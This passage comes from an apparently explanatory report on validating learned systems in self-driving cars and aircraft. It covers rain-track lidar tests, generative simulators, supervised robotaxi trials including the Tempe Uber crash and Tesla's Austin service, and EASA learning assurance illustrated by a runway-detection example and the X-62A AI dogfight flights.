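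They then calculated which natural rainfall each line represented, giving more weight to the realistic points:

equivalent rainfall = Σ (realism × rainfall) / Σ realism

Suppose three points have rainfall of 8, 10 and 16 mm/h and realism scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The plain average is 11.3 mm/h, but the equivalent rainfall is 9.5 mm/h, because the wettest point hardly resembles rain and so counts least. The researchers also estimated an uncertainty from the variation along the line and increased it when realism was low.

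As a last check, they placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared the number and strength of the reflections with recordings made in natural rain with the same type of lidar and dummy. If the results fell outside the natural range, they increased the uncertainty again.

| Line | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism | Lidar compared with natural rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 | Too many reflections |
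| II | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 | At or below the low end |
| III | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 | At or below the low end |
| IV | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 | Close |
| V | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 | Too many reflections |
| VI | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 | Close |

Xia and colleagues recommend lines IV and VI. The lidar check was worthwhile because it revealed a problem with line V. That line's drops were the most realistic, but the lidar detected the dummy too well, so a team testing there could have overestimated how well its lidar copes with rain.

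The result is less certain than its precise figures imply. The researchers chose how much to increase the uncertainties, so the ± figures are not ordinary confidence intervals. Line VI lies between IV and V, and its rainfall figures are interpolated from those two lines, which smooths out some of the variation. The same two lines had already scored best on simple measures of how evenly the rain fell. Both have realism scores below 0.5, so they may be the best lines on this track and still not be realistic enough. Even if they are, the check covers only one lidar and one target distance, and it doesn't show how a dark coat would look on camera in the same spray.

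### Simulators that generate the world

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates the simulated surroundings. Waymo built it by adapting Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for creating interactive 3D environments, to produce matching camera and lidar data as the simulated car drives.

Engineers can control the model by changing the car's driving, the layout of the scene or a written description. They can simulate what would have happened on a recorded drive if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding, or change the time of day from noon to night. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

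Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic and supports this with videos and interactive lidar scenes. The announcement includes no accuracy measurements and no comparison of how the driving software behaves in generated and real versions of the same event. Waymo claims an advantage over simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings, whose images break down when the car strays too far from the recorded route. A generative model fills in what the cameras did not record, so the picture stays convincing, but a tester may find it harder to notice which parts the model has guessed.

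Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that a learned simulator may match its recordings well and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. They suggest testing the simulator on data that wasn't used to train it or the driving software, to check new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors.

Researchers have begun to test whether simpler generative models produce plausible output. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) examines a model that generates the paths of cars changing lanes, but no images. The model was trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres on German motorways. Its paths looked realistic and did well on the usual measures, so the researchers checked them against limits on tyre grip, acceleration, sideways speed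 and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

For most types of manoeuvre, the share of generated paths that met all the limits was within about five percentage points of the share of real paths that did. The exception was cars crossing several lanes to the left, where 84.3% of the real paths met all the limits but only 74.5% of the generated ones did. Most of the difference came from jerk, where 98.3% of real paths and 76.6% of generated paths met the limit. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too few examples. If so, this is a concern for using generative models for rare events, because real data contains few examples of them.

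Real drivers sometimes broke the limits, some of which concern comfort rather than physics, so a violation doesn't prove that a manoeuvre is impossible. Comparing the generated data with real data is therefore more informative than the pass rate alone, and it can reveal errors in either direction. Cars cutting in from one side stayed within the limits 4.3 points more often in the generated data than in the real data. Simulated drivers who are a little too gentle could create false confidence, while ones who swerve more abruptly than real drivers could cause false alarms.

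Mammen and colleagues also found the model hard to control precisely. Engineers can adjust ten internal numbers to change a manoeuvre, but doubling an adjustment did not reliably double the effect, which also varied with the type of manoeuvre. A team that wants cars to cut in at a particular speed would have to check that the model produced that speed. These findings do not show how good Waymo's much larger model is. A simulated car can also follow a path that obeys every limit and still look different to the cameras than a real car would.

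### Generated scenes as release evidence

The best argument for generated scenes is that some situations are too rare or dangerous to record. No developer will send a test car into a tornado, and waiting for a fleet to encounter one would leave the software untested in the meantime. Generated sensor data can also test the perception software, which the Michigan test bypassed. In principle, an engineer could take a scene of a pedestrian crossing at dusk, change only the colour of her coat, and check whether the network still detects her.

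The more unusual a scene is, the less real data there is to validate a simulation of it. If the generator's training videos contain few people in dark coats at dusk, it may draw them as more visible than they would be in a real camera's recording. The driving network may have learned from similar data, in which case it will do well in the simulated scenes that the generator gets wrong. The generator also doesn't provide the frequency of the events it creates, so a team can't include a generated tornado in an estimate of the crash rate until it finds out how often the car would meet one.

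Generated scenes are already useful for finding failures, because engineers can investigate each failure and discard the false alarms. A pass is much less trustworthy, and before counting it as evidence for release, the team would need to put the generator through the credibility procedure, including repeating runs exactly and comparing them with physical tests.

A team can make this comparison for the dark coat, but not for a tornado. Suppose it stages 100 dusk crossings on a track with a dummy in a dark coat, then recreates them in the generator with the same distances and light. If the network misses the dummy in 20 of the real crossings but only 5 of the generated ones, the generator makes dark coats too easy to see, and the team should not count the network's passes on generated crossings. If the numbers are close, the team has a reason to trust generated crossings with similar coats,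 streets and light.

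## Track tests and supervised trials on public roads

Running a hundred dusk crossings with a dummy on a track helps check the simulator, and can also reveal faults that nobody thought to model, because the tests use the real camera, brakes and computer. Trials on public roads add real people, who hesitate, run and walk out from places where no tester would have put a dummy. These trials could also kill someone who never agreed to take part, so developers put a supervisor in the car and withdraw that person in stages.

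### From the track to an empty car

Developers largely set their own conditions for moving from one stage to the next. The plan below is a hypothetical example for a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h, but an assessor should expect a real plan to cover the same items.

| Stage | Supervisor's powers | Entry conditions | Stop rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Safety driver can brake and steer; track staff can stop the car by radio | No collisions in simulations of the planned tests; working override | The car hits a dummy, or the override fails once |
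| Safety driver at the wheel | Brake and steer at any time | 100 dusk crossings on the track without a hit, half of them with dark coats; automatic emergency braking switched on | An injury, or an intervention that prevented one, stops the whole fleet |
| Supervisor in another seat or a following car | Stop the car, but not steer it | 200,000 miles in which no safety driver had to steer to prevent a collision; the car can pull over by itself | A stop command fails or comes too late |
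| No one on board | Remote staff can advise the car or ask it to stop | 200,000 miles in which no stop command prevented a collision; approval by the release committee | An injury the car could have avoided, or a new type of failure |

Each step takes a power away from the supervisor, so the condition for entering it should be evidence that the car no longer needs the supervisor to have that power. A long record without crashes is not enough if safety drivers repeatedly intervened to prevent them. The track condition is also weaker than it looks, because 100 dummy crossings without a hit show only that the car hits fewer than about 3% of such dummies.

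The supervisor has very little time to intervene. In the example at the start of this report, a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which needs 16 metres to brake to a stop. If the software misses her, the safety driver has 1.7 seconds to notice her, realise that the car isn't going to brake, and press the pedal. A supervisor in a following car has 1.4 seconds if the radio link adds a delay of 0.3 seconds, and the test car may block the supervisor's view of her.

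### The tests an EU authority must see

EU approval of a fully automated vehicle cannot rest on simulation alone, so the European Commission lists physical tests that the approval authority must conduct or witness. The authority can skip only tests outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

On the track, the car has to keep its lane for at least five minutes, change lanes, and follow a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. It must cope with vehicles that cut in, including some that come too close for any car to avoid. It also has to avoid stationary vehicles, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. On the road, the authority checks how the car handles junctions, roundabouts, speed limits, pedestrian crossings, roadworks and signals from police officers.

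One track test checks that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Without this test, a car that braked hard for everything could do very well on the other track tests.

The manufacturer declares the system's limits, but the authority picks the speeds, targets and other test values. The authority also feeds false signals into the system to imitate broken components and, if the design includes a remote operator, has the operator override the car. In some of the valet-parking tests that the European Commission added in 2026, a person stops the moving car from outside or interferes with its controls from inside.

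The main list does not specify how many times the authority must repeat a test. A car that fails to detect one dummy in five has an 80% chance of passing a single crossing and a 51% chance of passing three in a row. The authority must vary the weather and light, but it does not have to put the dummy in a dark coat. For conditions it doesn't test, it relies on the manufacturer's evidence.

### The crash in Tempe

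On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk, and she was wearing a dark coat. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system and one safety driver, whom Uber called an operator. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's logs and its interior camera:

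| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software labels her a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; braking suppressed for one second | |
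| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; the software plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph | |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily into the car's path.

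Uber added the one-second suppression because it was worried about false alarms. During that second the software checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, but it did not alert her. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the car was programmed to slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

Removing the suppression alone would have made little difference, because the software was also allowed to increase its braking only slowly. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. With the faster increase in braking that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

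The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. When police re-enacted the scene under the same lighting, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague dressed like the pedestrian from 637 feet away. Investigators found that visibility at the site was much better than it appears in the dashcam video, where the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

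Uber had made such inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Managers could review the interior video but rarely did unless someone reported a colleague, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's recordings.

Uber's earlier crashes had given little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. But its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which its software could not handle properly. A stopping rule based on crashes would not have halted the trial, though one based on how the software labelled those pedestrians might have.

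### What a supervised trial needs

Uber took its cars off public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and cut time in the driver's seat from as much as 10 hours per shift to 4, with a compulsory break after 2 hours.

Shorter shifts are sensible but would not have prevented this crash. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times. Research on human vigilance helps explain why people stop watching a system that nearly always works, and trial designers have to assume that some supervisors will stop watching.

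Someone or something therefore has to watch the supervisor. Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a manager. The exact threshold matters. In Tempe, a chime after three seconds would have sounded three seconds before impact, about the last moment when a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time could still have stopped. A chime after four seconds would have left time to slow down but not to stop. Managers should also review randomly chosen video. If the operator's earlier shifts were anything like her last, ten minutes of footage would have exposed the problem.

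Automatic emergency braking should stay on during trials. Uber's setup switched off the Volvo's own system whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The two companies solved both technical problems after the crash, which suggests that Uber could have done so before putting the cars on the road.

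Uber also ended the braking suppression, made the car brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. The stop rules of any trial should let every employee make that request, since the person who notices a problem may not be in charge.

Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test with a person on board. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit. Under such a rule, someone outside the company would have had a chance to question the switch to a single operator.

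### Why disengagement counts mislead

A trial without crashes still produces disengagements, which California has long required companies to report. Dividing miles by disengagements gives a simple score, but it depends as much on the supervisors as on the software.

The system disengaged twice during the Tempe drive. The first time, 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took over and switched it back on 10 seconds after logging the event. The second disengagement came when she turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. Both count equally in a simple tally. The total would also have been two if an attentive operator had braked in time to save the woman.

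Companies also give their safety drivers different instructions. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, while another company might tell its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. Suppose two teams each drive 10,000 miles. The cautious team takes over 40 times, and 2 of those takeovers prevent a collision. The other team takes over 5 times, and 4 of those prevent a collision. The second team scores eight times better on miles per takeover, even though its software would have had twice as many collisions if no one had taken over.

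Counterfactual re-simulation estimates what would have happened if the supervisor had done nothing:

1. Engineers load the recording of the seconds before the takeover.
2. They start a simulation at the moment the supervisor acted, with the same software version but without the supervisor's action.
3. The software drives on, while models control how the other road users respond.
4. The engineers repeat the run with small changes, such as a pedestrian who walks a little faster or hesitates.
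5. They record how many runs end in a collision, and at what speed.

If 5 of 20 runs end in a collision, the takeover counts as a quarter of a collision. In 2020, Waymo published an analysis of this kind covering 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a supervisor at the wheel. It counted 18 actual collisions and minor contacts, and its simulations predicted another 29 if the supervisors had not taken over, so counting only the actual ones would have missed more than half of the total.

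Re-simulation solves only part of the problem. The other road users' reactions are guesses, and so is the sensor data once the simulated car leaves its recorded path. Because re-simulation starts from takeovers, it misses dangers that the supervisor overlooked and the car escaped by luck. The developer also usually runs the simulations on its own product. When Uber re-simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had revised the software with this crash in mind, so the result, though encouraging, is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

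### 100,000 miles without a crash

If a team drives 100,000 supervised miles without a crash, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below 3 per 100,000 miles, or about one per 33,000 miles. The human drivers in the insurance study of Waymo crashed about once per 246,000 miles, so a car that crashes about seven times as often as those drivers could also have this result.

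Even this bound applies to the car and supervisor together. If supervisors prevent nine out of ten crashes, the software alone could crash as often as once every 3,300 miles, and the team doesn't know what share supervisors actually prevent.

Now suppose the supervisors took over 12 times, and re-simulation shows that 3 of those takeovers prevented a collision. The best estimate for the software alone is one crash per 33,000 miles, which earlier looked like the upper limit. The new 95% limit is one per 13,000 miles. If the engineers can't agree on whether two more takeovers prevented collisions, and count them to be safe, the limit becomes one per 9,500 miles.

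### Tesla removes its monitors in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitors sat in the front passenger seat and, according to the news site Electrek, kept a finger on a kill switch, which could stop the car but not drive it. In July 2025, one monitor could not get a car moving again. A remote operator took over and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

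By mid-January 2026, the fleet had covered an estimated 800,000 miles and reported 14 crashes, which Fortune (2026) calculates as one per 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Electrek, cited in another Fortune article (2026), estimates that the fleet crashes nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do.

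That comparison is unfair to Tesla. Under the reporting rules in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a company must report property damage of any value if its automated car hit an object or was the only vehicle involved. Tesla's 14 reports include a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which few human drivers would report. But the count leaves out the crashes that monitors prevented. Electrek noted in autumn 2025 that there was no data on how often they did so, which meant nobody outside Tesla could judge whether the cars were ready to drive without monitors.

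Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes a video in which a second car follows one of the first empty robotaxis, though Tesla had not confirmed the second car's purpose. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'dan Otonom Sürüşte Yeni Eşik*, Tesla first moved its supervisors into cars that followed the robotaxis, then withdrew the supervisors and kept remote control for use when needed.

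In July 2026, Tesla said its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that, according to Tesla's AI chief, any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Tesla cars. But Tesla's filings include a May collision with a tree stump in Houston after a remote operator took control.

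In September, Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. According to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, Tesla had by then removed the monitors from most of its service outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permit rules still require them.

Tesla's latest safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October, 2.1 million of them in Austin. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing none, so the result is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injury crashes. But the estimate is Tesla's own, and it has to account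 for the cars driving mostly on slow streets. Tesla expected human drivers to have only slightly more than 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had nearly a 60% chance of hitting nobody. NHTSA is also looking into reports that the cars broke speed limits near schools.

Tesla had filed 43 robotaxi crash reports by November 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the maximum was 29 mph. Tesla filed 29 of these reports after February, while its robotaxis drove at least 3.1 million more miles, a rate of at most about one report per 107,000 miles. The rate seems to have fallen by nearly half since the monitored months, although the cities, hours and vehicles have changed too. Eight Cybercabs have crashed, four in the robotaxi service and four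 with test drivers. One of the test cars hit another car on a Philadelphia highway at 53 mph. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the four test-car crashes as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who was at fault.

Waymo usually enters a new city in stages. Its staff first drive the cars by hand to map the streets, and then trained specialists sit at the wheel while the software drives. The cars then carry only employees, with nobody at the wheel, before they open to the public. Tesla carried customers in Austin from the first day, with monitors who could stop the car but not steer it. Waymo's specialists can steer, so they can prevent more kinds of crash, and engineers can re-simulate the recording of each takeover. The employee-only stage limits the risk to public passengers, but it exposes pedestrians to cars with nobody at the wheel.

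## Taking a learned function from simulator to aircraft

Tesla carried customers in Austin during a supervised trial. An aircraft manufacturer can't do that, because the aviation authority has to certify the design before the aircraft carries paying passengers. The manufacturer therefore has to find weaknesses before certification, whereas a robotaxi company might find them in service.

It also gets fewer chances to find them. A robotaxi passes pedestrians all day, but an airliner lands only a few times a day, and close encounters between aircraft are so rare that the developers of ACAS X generated them from a statistical model. The permitted failure rates are also far lower than for cars. However, designers can expect more of pilots than of car owners, who may never have read the manual. Pilots train on each type of aircraft, follow written procedures and regularly practise emergencies in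 simulators.

### EASA's levels and the pilot's job

EASA (2026) sorts AI functions into four levels by the relationship between the system and its human user. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the sublevels in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The runway examples in this table are invented.

| Level | The system's role | The human's job | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
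| 0 | Processes information, with no link to a decision | None during the task | Sorts videos of past landings |
| 1A | Adds to what the pilot perceives | Fly, and judge whether the information is right | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Decide | Suggests abandoning the approach |
| 2A | Acts on tasks agreed beforehand | Supervise and take over if necessary | Flies the approach that the pilot selected |
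| 2B | Works with the pilot towards a shared goal | Supervise, and agree on changes of plan | Proposes another runway, then flies there |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Override if necessary, perhaps remotely | Lands with nobody on board |
| 3B | Decides and acts | None, since no override exists | Lands with no possibility of intervention |

These numbers don't match the SAE levels for cars. Adaptive cruise control alone makes a car SAE Level 1, but it would be Level 2 on EASA's scale because it changes the speed by itself under the driver's supervision. A function at EASA's Level 1 only informs or advises.

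A low AI level doesn't mean low risk. The AI level describes how much authority the system has, while the design assurance level (DAL) depends on how much harm a failure could cause. A system that only draws a runway outline has little authority, but if the outline is misplaced, a pilot who follows it in haze could land short of the runway.

At Level 1, the pilot must be able to tell good advice from bad, so EASA asks for operational explainability, which means giving the pilot understandable information about how the system reached its result, in time to use it. At Level 2, the pilot must also notice a wrong action in time to correct it. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. At Level 3, the human may be far away or absent, so designers can't rely on someone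 stepping in.

### Runway detection, from ODD to flight test

EASA's process for learned components is called learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it consists of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must perform well on inputs it was not trained on and remain stable under small disturbances.

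Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests at each level. Learning assurance adds a second V for data, training and model tests, making a W. The W came from a 2020 project by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, according to the company announcement in AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). The project used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example.

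The system below is similar, but all its numbers are invented. A camera in the aircraft's nose films the runway, and a network finds the runway's corners in each image. Conventional software then shows the pilot whether the aircraft is above or below the correct path. The pilot flies the aircraft, so this is a Level 1 function.

If the safety assessment classes misleading guidance as a "major" failure, the system needs DAL C, and the failure may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. That is once in 100,000 approaches if each flight takes an hour. Showing this through flight tests alone would take 300,000 approaches without a failure. A test aircraft that made 20 approaches a day, 200 days a year, would need 75 years.

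The team therefore adds a conventional check that compares the network's result with the aircraft's satellite position and blanks the display if they disagree. If the check catches 99 out of 100 misleading results, the network can be allowed to fail once in 1,000 approaches. Demonstrating that rate takes 3,000 approaches, or 150 days of flying. As with a car's camera and lidar, the reduction in test flying is smaller if the network and the check tend to fail together, for example because an outdated survey of the runway has corrupted both the training data and the check. EASA does not accept a lower assurance level for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system, so the network must still meet DAL C.

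The first step is to define the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for this because EASA's guidelines require the definition but don't explain how to produce it. The team has to describe both the flights on which pilots may use the system and the inputs that the network must handle. The flights might be daytime approaches to paved runways in visibility of at least 5 km. The inputs would then be defined by distances from 4 km down to 500 metres, runway widths from 30 to 60 metres, and limits on bank angle, glare and dirt on the lens.

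The team also has to convert the accuracy the pilot needs into pixels. If the camera's 60-degree view is 4,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.015 degrees. At 3 km, an error of 10 pixels changes the calculated height by about 8 metres. The team sets 10 pixels as the limit and counts an approach as a network failure if the error exceeds it for two seconds.

Next, the team films approaches to 200 runways and keeps 30 of those runways, with 100 approaches to each, for the final test. It divides the data by runway because the camera takes 20 pictures a second and successive pictures are nearly identical. Dividing the images at random would put near-copies of the training images in the test set. The team also sets aside some of the other runways for choosing the training settings. Machine-learning engineers call the images from these runways the validation set, although they have little to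 do with validating an aircraft.

The final test can miss wrong labels. Suppose software uses the aircraft's recorded position to calculate where the corners should appear in each image. If the camera points 0.1 degrees away from its assumed direction, every label is off by about 7 pixels. The network will learn this error and still get a perfect score on test images whose labels have the same error. Gaps in the data are easier to find, because the team can count the approaches for each condition in the ODD. If only 40 of the 3,000 test approaches were towards a low sun, 40 successes show only that the network fails in fewer than about 7% of such approaches.

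The third step is training, which takes place on the ground and ends before the model is deployed. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules do not permit learning during operation, and the FAA is also limiting its initial approvals to models that stay fixed once deployed. The team records the data, settings and software used to train each version of the model so that an investigator can trace a bad output to its origin. The team has to qualify the training software only if it wants the authority to accept that software as part of the evidence. EASA prefers developers to rely on evidence about the fixed model instead.

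The team can now verify the model on the 30 reserved runways. EASA asks for a quantified bound on how the network will perform on new inputs, which is hard to establish because approaches to the same runway may be almost repeats of one test. Suppose the network fails on runways with unusual markings. If the team flies 100 approaches to each runway without a failure, it can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of runways cause trouble, not that the network fails less than once in 1,000 approaches. It would learn more from ten approaches to each of 300 runways. Engineers also blur and brighten the images slightly to check that small changes don't produce large errors.

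The fifth step is to verify the model on the aircraft's own computer, which has less memory and power than the ones used for training, so engineers often round the network's weights. If they run the 3 million test images on both computers, the two sets of corner positions might differ by more than 10 pixels in 300 images. If those images are scattered, each error lasts no more than a twentieth of a second and does no harm, but if they come in unbroken runs of 40, they could amount to seven misleading approaches, more than twice the permitted rate. Delays also matter, because an aircraft at a typical approach speed descends nearly 2 metres in half a second. Changing the processor later requires a new analysis, because the original approval doesn't automatically carry over.

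Finally, the team validates the whole function with pilots. Because the pilots' steering changes what the camera sees, the team starts in a closed-loop simulator. It might find that pilots overcorrect when the marker jitters, or that they stop looking at the runway lights. The team then flies 150 approaches in a real aircraft. Even if none fails, these flights show only that the failure rate is below about 2%, so they can't replace the earlier evidence. But they can reveal the misaligned camera if the team measures the aircraft's height with a separate instrument.

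Some of the flights should go outside the ODD, for example towards a snow-covered runway, to check that the display goes blank. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that at the limits of its ODD an AI system might stop answering or make up an answer without telling the user. Outlining a taxiway with no warning would be an example of a made-up answer.

### Rules and standards still in progress

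EASA has not finished its rules for such a system. Its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, sets general requirements, and a second is supposed to connect them to the existing rules for each area of aviation.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September |
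| Second proposal | Application to individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing learned components | Draft in late October 2026; publication planned for 31 December |

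AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports the September status. The concept paper is guidance, not law, and EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last planned under its current AI roadmap. For now, EASA handles applications one by one, using special conditions based on the concept papers.

ED-324/ARP6983 has two numbers because two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International, are writing it together. According to their joint committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, and only DAL C or below. The first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the December date and lists June 2027 as the target for a companion report on use cases.

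Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is mainly worried about the schedule, because its own rulemaking depends on the standard. The FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of how well the finished model works. The runway example suggests that both kinds of evidence are necessary. A review of the development process could catch the misaligned camera, which tests with the same faulty labels would miss. But the rounding errors appear only in tests of the finished product.

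### The X-62A flights

The US military has let learned software fly a fighter aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in combat. It chose the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as its test. In August 2020, several teams' AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

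The agents taught themselves to fight in simulations that rewarded good actions. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports "billions" of these simulations. According to the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. An agent could therefore have learned to win with turns that would break a real aircraft. The team added the structural limits before the first flight.

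The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Using it let DARPA skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft, saving at least a year. In December 2022, agents from four teams flew it over several days against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. The announcement doesn't describe the differences, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents flew a little less precisely or made different decisions.

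The engineers could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off, and the pilots switched between agents in flight to compare them. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software were changed over 21 test flights. Changing the software this often is efficient for research, because each flight can correct a fault found on the previous one, but it would be a poor way to collect evidence for certification, because each flight tests different software.

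The X-62A first flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots in autumn 2023. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Covering 2,000 feet at that speed takes 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot who waited until the aircraft were that close would have had almost no time to react. The Air Force has classified the results, including who won.

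The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently, but Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they never had to take control in the earlier flights either. This is good evidence that agents trained in simulation can fly a real fighter through demanding manoeuvres without alarming experienced test pilots. These flights were the first to show this with a crewed opponent nearby.

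The record is much weaker as evidence of a low failure rate. If 21 flights pass without an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. That limit treats all the agents and software versions as one system. If four agents had shared the flights equally, each would have flown about five times, and the limit for any one of them would be about 45%. It is also unclear how many of the flights were dogfights, because Kohler presents the 21 flights as the campaign's total, while the magazine says they came before the dogfights.

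The pilots may also have come close to using the switch, even though they never did. Test pilots who know the plan for each manoeuvre may tolerate a near miss that would make other pilots take over. The flights took place in controlled airspace against cooperating opponents, and safety depended partly on planning and on the crew. The record doesn't show that the agents could fly safely without a pilot on board, or cope with an opponent who ignored the test rules.

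Kohler quotes the test school's commandant as saying the team had "fundamentally changed the conversation" about using such software safely. The claim is reasonable for supervised research. But for civil certification, the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 would not cover the agents, because they learned by trial and error instead of from labelled examples.

DARPA also tried to measure whether pilots trusted the agents. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew jet trainers while sensors recorded their physical responses. DARPA wanted to find out whether a pilot could leave the dogfight to the agent and concentrate on the wider battle, which is safe only if the agent deserves that trust.

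### Certifying advisory functions now, or waiting

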